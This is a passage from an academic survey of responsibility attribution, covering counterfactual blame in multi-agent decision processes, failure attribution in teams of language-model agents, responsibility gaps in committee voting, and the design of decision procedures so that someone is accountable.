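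Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the first agent has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the second 1/2, because only the first could have won the game by changing a single card. If we apply the averaging method with equal weight on all 19 alternatives, the degrees are about 0.32 and 0.61. The second agent is now more responsible because it had more ways to change the result. Even with a complete log and a known model, the ranking depends on whether we care more about how close an agent came to being decisive or how many opportunities it missed.

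The choice of definition also often mattered across 250 games. With six cards each, the two agents took 12 actions between them. In most of these games, Halpern and Pearl's definition classed at least two actions as causes that Triantafyllou and colleagues would class as contingencies, and the but-for test did so for at least three. In the most affected games, correcting the definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. Some corrections made little difference. For example, removing non-minimal causes changed the Chockler–Halpern degrees in only one game.

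### Searching for causes

To find these causes, Triantafyllou and colleagues tried every combination of up to four changes, which soon becomes impractical as logs get longer. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a faster method, which picks a step, an agent and an alternative action, then either adds another change or replays the episode to see whether the outcome is different.

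Monte Carlo tree search, a technique common in game-playing programs, chooses what to try next. The search favours branches that scored well but sometimes explores ones it has rarely visited. A set of changes scores well if it gives an agent a high degree of responsibility or brings the team closer to winning. Once a set reverses the outcome, the search skips any larger set that contains it, because that set cannot be minimal.

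Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on lost games of TeamGoofspiel, Euchre and Spades. They used 50 games for each hand size and ran ten searches per game. In Euchre with ten cards each, the search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while trying every combination could take more than 10 billion. For Spades, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion.

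The comparison is somewhat generous to the new method, because an exhaustive search has to continue after finding the right answer to rule out a better one. Counting only the steps each took to find the answer, the new method needed about a fifth as many as the best exhaustive search in one setting and at least 30% fewer in four others. An investigator who stops the search early also cannot be sure of having found the highest degree of responsibility.

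In those tests the search used the true values of the hidden noise, which a real investigator would not have. Triantafyllou and Radanovic also inferred ten sets of values consistent with the log and averaged the resulting degrees of responsibility. In more than three-quarters of those runs, neither agent's degree was off by more than 0.25. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and they concluded that even unlimited computing power would not always remove the error, because the log may contain too little information about the noise.

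### Assumptions that the log cannot check

A more basic difficulty is that different causal models can fit the same data perfectly and still lead to different answers. In the river example, B dumps if u is below 0.6 when A dumps, and if u is below 0.3 when A holds back. In a second model, B dumps if u is above 0.7 when A holds back, and the rest is unchanged. B still dumps 30% of the time when A holds back, so no amount of data about the factories could distinguish the two models. But u was below 0.6 on the day in question, so under the second model B would certainly not have dumped if A had held back. In a third model, B's behaviour in the two cases depends on separate random draws, so the log gives no information about what B would have done if A had held back.

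| Model of B's choice | Chance that B would still have dumped | Chance that A could have saved the fish |
|---|---|---|
| Low values of u lead to dumping in both cases | 50% | 50% |
| Low values in one case, high values in the other | 0% | 100% |
| Separate draws | 30% | 70% |

A's responsibility thus depends on a choice that the investigator has to make without evidence from the log.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible results. The action taken gave results 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and result 2 occurred. An alternative action would have given them probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. A model implies that the alternative would certainly have led to result 3, or certainly to result 4, depending on the order in which it assigns ranges of u to the results.

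Result 3 seems the wrong answer, because the alternative makes it less likely while leaving result 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such cases with a condition called counterfactual stability. In a replay, the result can change to a different one only if the alternative action makes that result more likely relative to the one that occurred. They propose the Gumbel-Max model, which satisfies this condition. It gives each possible result a score, equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a Gumbel distribution, and the result with the highest score occurs. A replay uses random numbers consistent with the logged result and changes only the probabilities.

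Triantafyllou and his colleagues use Gumbel-Max models in their 2022 and 2023 papers. The condition is a sensible assumption, but Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test assumptions of this kind. Investigators should therefore check whether other plausible models lead to the same verdict before blaming someone on the basis of a replay.

### Effects that pass through another agent

Letting other agents react to a changed action creates a further problem, because the outcome may change due to their reaction rather than the action itself. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) examines this in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI system suggests treatments and a clinician can override them. Suppose the system suggested treatment C, the clinician accepted it and the patient died. In a replay where the system suggests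 treatment E instead, the patient survives.

This seems to count against the system, but E may not have been a better treatment. The clinician might have rejected E and chosen something that worked. It would be odd to blame the system because its suggestion wasn't bad enough for the clinician to correct.

Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these possibilities by first replaying the episode with E and recording everything the clinician does. They then run it again with the system's actual suggestions, including C, but make the clinician act as in the replay with E. The clinician-specific effect is the patient's chance of survival in this final run minus the actual result, which is 0 because the patient died. If the clinician would have overridden E with a treatment that worked, the effect is 1. If the clinician would have accepted E, the final run matches what actually happened and the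 effect is 0.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which an AI system chose among eight combinations of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. The system had learned from a slightly inaccurate model of how well the drugs work. The "clinician" was another program, with a setting for how much it trusted the system. The researchers selected 9,197 alternative actions from episodes in which the patient died, each of which would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Nearly 40% of the system's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, even at a fairly high trust setting of 0.6. Much of the apparent effect of a better suggestion therefore came from the clinician responding differently.

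The average clinician-specific effect fell as the clinician's trust in the system rose, and reached zero when the clinician always accepted the system's suggestions. An older measure, which follows effects along chosen paths in the causal model, still gave the clinician a positive effect in that case. *Agent-Specific Effects* does not divide the total effect among everyone involved, but *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) does. It separates the part that passes through the agents from the part that passes through the state of the environment, then divides the agents' part among them.

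These effects also depend on an untestable assumption, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call noise monotonicity. The investigator orders the possible values of each variable and assumes that a higher noise value never moves the variable down that order. Of the three models of B's choice on the river, only the one in which low values of u always lead to dumping satisfies this assumption.

In a second simulation, where six agents moved across a graph and the true model was known, assuming the wrong order could cause large errors. In the sepsis simulation, five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave broadly similar results. But these were averages over thousands of actions, so the verdict on a single patient's treatment may be less reliable.

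### Decisive errors in teams of language-model agents

Developers now build systems in which several language models work on a task by passing messages, each with a different role, such as planning, searching the web or writing code. When such a system fails, someone usually has to read the log to find out why. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, propose automating this work, which they call failure attribution.

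Their definition is a but-for test. An agent's mistake is a decisive error if the system failed but would have succeeded had a correct action replaced the mistake. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure, and the task is to name the agent who made it and the step where it occurred.

The definition does not make fully clear what happens after the correction. In the Dec-POMDP work, the other agents continue to follow their policies, whereas Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make even a harmless early mistake decisive, because the adjustments made after correcting it would also repair a later fatal error. They clearly do not intend this, since they say that not every mistake leads to failure, but the definition needs a more precise rule for the later steps.

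Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed attempts at real-world questions. In practice, three experts judged where each attempt went wrong without replaying the logs. Of the 184 attempts, 126 came from teams of agents that an algorithm had assembled for a particular question, with logs of at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed general-purpose system, with logs of up to 130 steps.

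Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the errors in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 2025 when the model was not given the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
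|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random guess** | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| **Whole log** | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| **Step by step** | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| **Halving** | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, but on the shorter logs all three methods did worse than chance at finding the step. Access to the right answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy at finding the step from 15.3% to 25.5% on those logs. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero. Two reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently do better than GPT-4o.

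### Results in 2026

Those scores are now out of date. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, reports finding the decisive step in Who&When more accurately than methods based on language models, using a small specialised model that generates no text. It took 79% less time than the fastest of those methods. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) presents EMFA, which models how an error spreads through later steps. EMFA found the decisive step more accurately than any other method in its comparison, on both the assembled teams and Magentic-One.

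All the methods in that comparison still found the right agent much more often than the right step. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may speak many times, so a method can name the wrong step and still get the agent right. EMFA also did relatively well on long logs, though with some trade-off between finding the step and finding the agent. The evidence on log length is thin because each of the six length groups contained only 9 to 11 logs, so one log could change a group's score by about 10 percentage points.

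*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces a benchmark that, like Who&When, has one correct agent and one correct step for each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has a single correct answer and collects several people's views of each one. Language models did well when researchers sampled many answers from them and compared the resulting ranking of steps with the range of human views.

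This conflicts less with the earlier results than it appears to, because ranking several plausible steps is easier than naming the one that a particular group of labellers agreed on. The same work reports that the models' explanations agree well with those of human experts, but a language model graded the agreement, so that result needs independent confirmation.

### Where the decisive error misleads

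Like the but-for test, the definition has a weakness when several errors would each have been enough to cause the failure. If one agent misreads a date, another independently uses the wrong formula, and either mistake alone would spoil the answer, then neither error counts as decisive. The 2022 definition handles this case because it covers sets of actions that together would have changed the outcome.

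The opposite difficulty arises when errors do harm only in combination. Suppose a research agent reports a wrong figure and a checking agent approves it. Correcting either mistake would have saved the answer, so both are decisive, but the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error assigns all the responsibility to the research agent. The Shapley value would assign half to each agent. Choosing the earliest error makes labels simpler, but it gives no reason to think the checker was less responsible.

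The labels in Who&When do not always follow the definition. When several agents had made mistakes, the three experts were instructed to choose the agent that made the most serious one, but the definition selects the earliest decisive error, which may belong to a different agent. The experts had to pick an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, and they were told to "allow for some subjectivity". They spent about 84 hours on the 184 logs, were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and disagreed about some of the uncertain cases before discussing them. A method's score on the dataset therefore measures its agreement with these experts, which may not be the same as finding the error whose correction would have changed the result.

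Rerunning the system from the corrected step would be a better test, but not a conclusive one, because language models' output is usually partly random and websites change. Unless the developers stored the random choices and the pages the agents saw, a rerun shows only what might happen next time, which may differ from what would have happened in the recorded run.

Even a correct label identifies only where a repair would have worked. Suppose a web-searching agent returns an outdated page because the planning agent gave it the wrong search terms, or because its developers gave it no way to check dates. The searching agent's step may be the easiest to correct, but that agent had no reason to act differently. The experts partly allowed for this by visiting websites to see whether the missing information had been available. However, the definition doesn't consider what an agent knew or could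 reasonably have done.

This matters less for debugging, which is what Zhang and colleagues designed the method for. They found that their methods were often wrong about individual logs, but all three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-searching agent as the one that made the largest number of decisive errors across the logs. Developers can use that result to decide which component to improve first, but it is not a reason to blame the component, which may have had the hardest job.

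## Decisions for which no single agent is responsible

Suppose that missiles can be launched only if a president, a defence minister and a chief of staff all consent, and that each answers without knowing what the others said. If all three consent, each is counterfactually responsible for the launch, because each could have prevented it by refusing. If any of them refuses, there is no launch, and nobody is counterfactually responsible for that, because no single person could have guaranteed a launch. Even if that person consented, either of the others might have refused.

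### The gap as a set of outcomes

Naumov and Tao define the responsibility gap of a decision procedure as the set of its outcomes for which no single agent is individually responsible. An outcome here is one particular way in which the procedure can end, so a result such as "no launch" can cover several outcomes. If Z is the set of all of them,

gap = { z in Z : no agent is counterfactually responsible at z }.

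Three people with two options each can answer in eight ways. One leads to a launch, and the other seven make up the gap, the set of outcomes for which no single person is responsible. A procedure is gap-free if it has no such outcomes. Mohsen and Naumov note that some writers call the gap a responsibility void.

The launch rule also allows diffusion of responsibility as defined in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), because all three people are responsible if the missiles are launched.

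Whether this gap is a defect depends on which outcome is harmful. If a launch would start a nuclear war, the gap may not matter, since few people would object that nobody is to blame for the missiles staying put, although an officer who refused to launch might fairly expect some credit. But if the missiles are interceptors that would have protected a city, not launching is the disaster, and under the same rule there are seven ways it can happen without anyone being responsible.

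Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, make a similar point about hiring. A committee may worry more about rejecting good candidates than about inviting poor ones, who will probably do badly at the interview. It then has more reason to want someone responsible for each rejection than for each invitation.

### The discursive dilemma

The example philosophers discuss most is the discursive dilemma, which Philip Pettit introduced in 2001. In Duijf and Van De Putte's version, a three-person committee decides whether to interview a candidate for an academic job. The members vote separately on whether she is a good researcher, a good teacher and a reliable administrator, and the committee interviews her only if a majority says yes to each question.

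| Question | A | B | C | Majority or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is she a good researcher?** | no | yes | yes | yes, 2 to 1 |
| **Is she a good teacher?** | yes | no | yes | yes, 2 to 1 |
| **Is she a reliable administrator?** | yes | yes | no | yes, 2 to 1 |
| **Should she be invited?** | no | no | no | invited |

She passes on all three criteria, so the committee invites her, although every member thinks she should not be invited. If the invitation turns out to be a mistake, each member can say they were against it.

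In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit uses cases like this to argue that an organised group can be fully fit to be held responsible even when its members are not, because they may have excuses that the group lacks. A can say that she gave her honest opinion and that the rule determined the outcome. The committee has no such excuse, since it accepted all three premises and acted on them. According to Braham and van Hees, Pettit also worried that people who could not be blamed for what their group did might organise it to serve themselves.

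Braham and van Hees replied in a 2011 article, *Responsibility Voids*, that such gaps are much rarer than Pettit suggests. On their account, A is responsible if she was a cause of the invitation and had a reasonable alternative with a higher avoidance potential. B and C can vote in 64 ways between them. A's actual votes would make her a cause of an invitation in 8 of these, while voting no on every question would make her a cause in none. The same is true of B and C, so all three are responsible.

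This reply works only if it is reasonable to vote insincerely. To avoid responsibility, A would have had to call the candidate a bad teacher and an unreliable administrator, and she believes neither. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) argue that such strategic voting can be permissible, and they use the term "normative void" for the responsibility gap that appears if it is forbidden. Their view is plausible for a hiring committee, whose members know that their answers will decide the matter. It is much less plausible for jurors who have sworn to answer each question truthfully, so Pettit's argument still has force in their case.

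Under the strict counterfactual test, there is a responsibility gap even if members may vote however they like. A could not have guaranteed that the candidate would not be invited, because B and C could have outvoted her on every question. Under the but-for test, all three members are responsible, since any of them could have changed the result by switching one yes to a no.

Braham and van Hees also describe epistemic voids, which arise from justified but false beliefs. Suppose factories A and B each have 10 kg of pollutant, it takes 15 kg to kill the fish, and each factory has excellent reason to be certain that the other will not dump. Each then thinks dumping is as safe as not dumping, so neither is responsible when both dump and the fish die. Braham and van Hees thought the conditions for such cases were too peculiar to worry about in committees.

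### Which committee rules have gaps

Duijf and Van De Putte ask which rules produce responsibility gaps when insincere voting is allowed. They consider groups of three or more who vote yes or no on several criteria. Each criterion needs a set number of yes votes, more than one but fewer than the whole group. The rule then turns the group's answers into a decision. A member is responsible for the decision if voting differently would have been at least as good for avoiding it whatever the others did, and better in some cases. Unlike avoidance potential, this comparison requires no probabilities.

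Their main theorem gives a fairly simple test for whether a rule has a gap for a given decision. The best votes for avoiding the decision are those that no other vote improves on. The rule has no gap for that decision if and only if none of these votes would lead to the decision if the group as a whole gave the same answers. In the discursive dilemma, the best way to avoid inviting the candidate is to vote no on everything, and a committee that answers no to everything does not invite her, so somebody is always responsible for an invitation. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that the same holds whenever each criterion can count only for the decision or only against it.

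Responsibility gaps can arise when the same answer counts for a decision in some circumstances and against it in others. In one example, three experts assess a farming policy by voting on whether it would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The policy goes ahead only if the experts vote that it would create no inequality and the other two votes have the same result.

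Suppose all three experts say that there would be no inequality, that there would be a surplus, and that nobody needs it. The policy is rejected, but none of them is responsible, because no vote was clearly better for getting it adopted. For example, if the other two experts had disagreed about the surplus, a vote denying it could have led to adoption if they agreed that nobody needed a surplus, but to rejection if they agreed that there was a need. If the experts adopt the policy, however, at least one of them is always responsible.

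Under another of their rules, the committee invites candidates who meet all three criteria, rejects those who meet none, and puts the rest aside for discussion. Meeting one more criterion can move a candidate into the discussion group or out of it, so no vote is better than any other for avoiding discussion, and nobody is ever responsible when a candidate is put aside. A committee that can postpone a decision may therefore have an option for which no member is ever responsible.

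Duijf and Van De Putte also show that, for rules that settle each criterion by simple majority, if somebody is always responsible for a decision, then a majority of the group always is.

### Gaps and fragmentation

By 2018, Braham and van Hees had accepted that their arguments about committees are not convincing for other kinds of interaction. In their example, two friends have agreed to meet but forgotten to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central, and each place was equally likely. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither could have made it less likely by going to the other place. This failure is minor, but Braham and van Hees point out that coordination failures can also be serious, and cite a case from Indian share-cropping that the economist Samuel Bowles described as one of the sources of poverty.

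They then ask whether a procedure could avoid gaps altogether, and what drawback it would have. They identify fragmentation, which occurs when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. Suppose a committee is choosing between Ben, Alice and Charlie for a job in economics. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, while Charlie is an econometrician. The candidates tie, and the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben.

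| Member's vote | Responsible for hiring a social choice theorist? | Responsible for hiring a man? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben (the chair)** | yes | yes |
| **Alice** | yes | no |
| **Charlie** | no | yes |

The member who voted for Alice helped produce the tie, and so helped get Ben appointed. This member is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have been less likely to lead to it. But the member is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because no other vote was less likely to lead to that.

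Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure with neither gaps nor fragmentation has a dictator, meaning an agent who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do. They make the following assumptions:

- A finite group chooses between at least three outcomes.
- Any set of outcomes can count as a feature, as long as it contains at least one outcome and not all of them.
- Each agent assigns probabilities to what the others may do, and every available option is reasonable.
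- Responsibility for a feature depends on the NESS test and avoidance potential, as in their earlier account.
- A strategy that does the most to promote a feature is also among the best for avoiding its opposite.

They acknowledge that it may be hard to establish exactly when the last assumption holds.

To see why the theorem is true, suppose a procedure has neither gaps nor fragmentation. Then every feature of the result has somebody responsible for it, and all the responsible agents are responsible for the same features, so anyone responsible for one feature is responsible for all of them. An agent who has done the most to promote outcome x is not responsible for the feature "not x". If the result is not x, that agent is therefore responsible for none of its features. So if everybody backs x, the result must be x, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the result.

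Suppose the smallest group that can force x has at least two members. One member backs y, the rest of the group backs x, and everyone outside the group backs z. The result must be x, y or z, because nobody would be responsible for any other result. Braham and van Hees show that if a group gets the outcome it backs while everyone else backs other outcomes, it can force that outcome whatever the others do.

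- If the result is z, the outsiders can force z, which is impossible because the original group can force x.
- If the result is x, the group can force x without the member who left, so it was not the smallest.
- If the result is y, the member who left can force y alone. Having everyone else back z then shows in a similar way that this member can also force x alone, so again the group was not the smallest.

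All three cases lead to a contradiction, so the smallest group has only one member. The same argument works for every outcome, and the agent must be the same each time, because two agents could not each be able to force a different outcome.

The proof requires at least three possible outcomes. If three people choose between two options by majority vote, everyone who voted for the winning option is responsible for the result, and nobody else is. The vote leaves no responsibility gap or fragmentation, and no voter is a dictator.

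The theorem also establishes only that at least one combination of choices leads to a gap or fragmentation, not how often either will occur. Braham and van Hees describe a game in which three players each choose x, y or z. The result is x if anyone chooses x, y if anyone chooses y and nobody chooses x, and z only if all three choose it. If all three choose z, and each is certain that the others will, there is neither a gap nor fragmentation. If one chooses x instead, that player is responsible for every feature of the result, while the others are responsible only for the rejection of y.

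Braham and van Hees conclude that we should accept fragmentation, because dictators are usually undesirable or infeasible and gaps let culpable people escape responsibility. They acknowledge that fragmentation makes it harder to compare how much each person is responsible for, and that people who had an equal say in a decision may end up with unequal responsibility for it. It can also make people responsible for outcomes that conflict with their values. On their account, people in Florida and New Hampshire who voted for Ralph Nader in 2000 were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because they could have voted for Al Gore, even though most of them were ideologically far from Bush.

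The last of these complaints seems the weakest, since people are often responsible for results they did not want. The first complaint matters when someone has to set a punishment or divide compensation, but even then there are people to hold responsible.

### Elected dictatorship

Naumov and Tao reach a related result with the stricter counterfactual test. They model a procedure as a tree and first assume perfect information, so each agent sees every earlier choice. An agent is a dictator at a point in the tree if they can guarantee any outcome they choose from that point on. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every path through the tree passes through a point where some agent is a dictator. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* uses the same definition for two or more alternatives.

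Suppose the members of a faculty elect a dean, who then decides alone whether to close a small department. This is an elected dictatorship, because whoever wins can guarantee either result. The dean is therefore responsible whether the department closes or stays open. Now suppose the provost must approve any closure. This protects the department from a reckless dean, but it also creates a responsibility gap. If the dean leaves the department open, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed that it would close.

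In an elected dictatorship, every path through the decision tree reaches a dictator, but no election is required. Suppose all 100 American senators vote aloud, one after another, on a bill that needs a simple majority, and the vice president votes only to break a tie. After a 50–50 vote, the vice president is a dictator and is responsible for the result. But if the bill passes by 51 votes to 49, nobody is responsible for its passing, because even if the last senator to speak could have created a tie, the vice president might still have passed the bill. This procedure is not an elected dictatorship because some paths never reach a dictator.

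Naumov and Tao prove that, under perfect information, a procedure is gap-free if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. Elected dictatorships are gap-free because an agent who was a dictator at some point on the path could have guaranteed a different result, and is therefore responsible for whatever happened.

For the other direction, suppose the only possible results are yes and no, and some path has no dictator at any point. There must be a first point on that path at which someone can guarantee a result, because whoever makes the last choice can guarantee at least the result it leads to. Say Alice can guarantee yes at this first point. Nobody else can guarantee no, since Alice could stop them. Alice cannot guarantee no either, since she would then be a dictator.

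Some possible next move must also leave Alice able to guarantee yes and nobody able to guarantee no. Otherwise, every move that kept her power to guarantee yes would let someone guarantee no. That person would have to be Alice, and she would already have been able to guarantee no before the move. Repeating this step eventually leads to a yes that nobody could ever have prevented, which is a gap.

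This argument does not work with three outcomes. Suppose a chair can either choose x or let a deputy choose between y and z. The chair could have avoided x, and the deputy could have avoided y or z, whichever occurred, so every result has someone responsible for it. But if the chair chooses x, there is no dictator on the path, since the chair could not guarantee y or z. There is a gap if, like Braham and van Hees, we also require someone to be responsible for each feature of the result. When the chair chooses x, one feature of the result is "not z", and nobody is responsible for it because nobody could have guaranteed z.

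A gap-free procedure can still allow diffusion. If the dean could decide alone but hands the decision to a deputy, both are responsible for what the deputy decides, because the dean could have decided the other way. This seems right, since a manager should not be able to escape blame by delegating.

Eliminating a gap for one decision can also leave a gap in the decision before it. In the faculty's election, a one-sided vote leaves nobody responsible for the choice of dean, even if the winner had promised to close the department. In the theorem, the election is only a step toward the decision about the department, so this does not count as a gap.

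The result is weaker when agents cannot see everything that has happened. For this case, Naumov and Tao define two variations of elected dictatorship, one stricter than the other. They show that every procedure that meets the stricter definition is gap-free and that every gap-free procedure meets the looser one, but neither converse holds. Part of the difficulty is that an agent can have power without knowing how to use it, like the candidate who drew straws for his council seat.

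### What the result depends on

The equivalence with elected dictatorship applies only if somebody must be responsible for every outcome. If a launch is the only harm that matters, then under the launch rule someone is already responsible for every harmful outcome, even though none of the three people is a dictator. Giving one person a veto over the harm is enough, because that person could always have prevented it. A veto is not enough if both results can be harmful, as with the interceptors, because a veto over launching doesn't let its holder guarantee a launch.

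The equivalence also depends on the counterfactual test. The table shows who is responsible under the launch rule according to each of the four main tests.

| Who refuses | Result | But-for | Counterfactual | Seeing-to-it | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | launch | all three | all three | nobody | all three |
| One person | no launch | that person | nobody | that person | that person |
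| Two people | no launch | nobody | nobody | those two | those two |
| All three | no launch | nobody | nobody | all three | all three |

Only the NESS test always finds someone responsible, although on its own it is a test of causation. The seeing-to-it test finds someone responsible in every case where the counterfactual test finds no one, but it has its own gap when the missiles are launched. In this example, at least one of these two tests always finds a responsible agent, which supports Naumov's proposal to combine them.

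When three people choose between two options by secret ballot and majority rule, none of them can guarantee either result, so under the counterfactual test no one is responsible for the outcome. Under Braham and van Hees's account, everyone who voted for the winning option is responsible. Their account is better for deciding whom to blame after a bad vote, because it would be odd to excuse people who voted for a harmful plan just because they could have been outvoted. The counterfactual test is more useful for designing a procedure that ensures at least one person will be able to stop a disaster.

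A group can also be responsible where no individual is. If the interceptors stay on the ground, the president, the minister and the chief of staff could together have guaranteed a launch, and no smaller group could have. They are therefore a minimal coalition, and the tests for coalitions hold them responsible as a group. Braham and van Hees accept that gaps may disappear in this way, and suggest that their theorem could be read as showing the limits of holding only individuals responsible. But being able to guarantee a launch together does not make the three an organised body of the kind Pettit had in mind, so any blame may still have to fall on them as individuals.

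## Changing a decision procedure so that someone is responsible

The designers of a decision procedure can sometimes close a responsibility gap by changing who acts when, or who knows what. Naumov proposes a research field for this, which he calls responsible mechanism design. Traditional mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules under which self-interested agents produce fair or efficient results. Naumov wants rules that make individuals accountable for their part in a joint decision. He thinks this has become practical because machines can follow complicated protocols and exchange messages quickly, while people have mostly had to rely on majority votes, delegation and fixed hierarchies.

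The properties a good procedure should have depend on its use, and they often conflict. A designer may want to avoid gaps, diffusion, fragmentation and dictators. Naumov adds "distributed responsibility", which means that every agent is responsible in at least one possible outcome and so has a stake in the decision.

### Making agents act in order

Suppose two self-driving cars are the same distance from an intersection, and they collide if both slow down or both keep their speed. If they choose at the same moment, neither can guarantee safety or make a crash certain, so neither is responsible for a collision under the counterfactual or the seeing-to-it test. If one car chooses first and transmits its choice, the second can always do the opposite, and is solely responsible for any collision. This closes the responsibility gap but does not distribute responsibility, because the first car is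 never responsible.

Jiang and Naumov point out that road rules such as give-way signs and priority to the right already set the order in which drivers must decide. Under the counterfactual test, replacing simultaneous choices with ordered ones never widens a gap, because an agent who could guarantee safety without seeing the others' choices can still do so after seeing them. For the same reason, ordering cannot remove existing diffusion. For example, the two factories with 10 kg of pollutant each are both responsible when both dump, whether or not they take turns.

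Who chooses last can matter a great deal. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* describes a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume, and the competition requires a woman and a man in the same colour. They forget to coordinate and turn up in three different colours, so the judges disqualify them. None of the three could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. The table shows what happens if they instead choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices.

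| Order | Responsible for a disqualification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann, Bob, Charles** | Bob and Charles | Either man could have copied Ann |
| **Bob, Ann, Charles** | Ann and Charles | Ann could have copied Bob, and Charles could have copied Ann |
| **Bob, Charles, Ann** | Ann | Ann could have copied either man, but neither man could be sure that she would |

Swapping Bob and Charles gives the other three orders. All six close the gap, but only the two in which Ann goes last leave exactly one person responsible.

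In other cases a gap remains whatever order the agents choose in. In Mohsen and Naumov's example of three factories that must each use one of two lakes, six of the eight combinations of choices kill the fish in some lake. If the factories choose in turn, the third is responsible in two of the six, because it could have used a safe lake and did not. In the other four, the first two factories' choices leave the third no way to save all the fish. Nobody is responsible in these four, because the second factory could not have guaranteed safety either, since the third might still have chosen badly.

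### The clemency board and the governor

In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a clemency board and the governor both support it. Suppose they both refuse, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later proves his innocence. If they decided simultaneously, neither could have guaranteed clemency, so neither is counterfactually responsible for his death. In practice, the board decides first. If it supports clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible, because the board alone could not have guaranteed clemency and the governor cannot overrule it. The same problem arises, with the roles swapped, if the governor decides first.

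It seems wrong to excuse a board whose refusal made the execution certain. The seeing-to-it test is meant for such cases, but it needs a definition that works for multi-step decisions. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Qi Shi rejects two existing versions. Under the strategic version, the governor sees to the execution if he planned to refuse whatever the board did. But once the board has refused, nobody else can tell what he planned, and a plan he never acted on is not a guilty act. Under the achievement version, whoever removed the last chance of a different result saw to the result. A doctor who neglects a dying patient for six days and cures her on the seventh would then be responsible for seeing to her recovery, although the patient might have died on any of the first six days.

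Shi combines the two ideas. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if the agent

- had the power to guarantee the outcome from the start,
- kept that power throughout, and
- took the step that removed the last chance of a different outcome.

The doctor fails the second condition because she risked the patient's death by waiting. The board meets all three conditions when it refuses clemency. The governor meets them when the board supports clemency and he refuses it, so each execution has someone responsible for it.

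Shi proves that this holds generally for two agents who take turns and see each other's choices. For any outcome that was not inevitable, at least one of them is responsible under the counterfactual test or the new seeing-to-it test. At every point in such a game, either one agent can guarantee the outcome or the other can prevent it. If the agent whose step made the outcome certain had always been able to guarantee it, that agent saw to it. If not, the other agent could at some point have prevented it and is therefore counterfactually responsible.

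The argument fails with three agents because, when one agent cannot guarantee an outcome, preventing that outcome may require the other two to act together. *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. By late 2014, the state parole board had made clear that it would oppose clemency, the governor supported clemency, and the state legislature was considering a bill to let the governor decide alone. In the model, if the legislature rejects the bill and the board refuses clemency, nobody is responsible for keeping Beach in prison. The board no longer passes the seeing-to-it test because the legislature could have taken away the board's power at the start.

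This result is hard to accept. The board makes the same refusal as before, with the same effect, but it is excused because the legislature had a power that it did not use. The first of Shi's three conditions therefore seems too strict. In reality, the Montana House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency that November.

Whether ordering works also depends on the exact definition of responsibility. Suppose factories A, B and C hold 20, 10 and 10 kg and choose in the order B, C, A. Naumov reports that exactly one factory is then responsible whenever the fish die. If B and C both dump, that factory is C, because its load made the deaths certain. On Shi's definition, C is not responsible, because with only 10 kg it could not have guaranteed the deaths from the start, so the responsibility gap remains. A designer also needs more than one test,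 because Shi proves that in turn-based games, unlike in games with simultaneous choices, neither form of responsibility can be defined through the other.

### Hiding information

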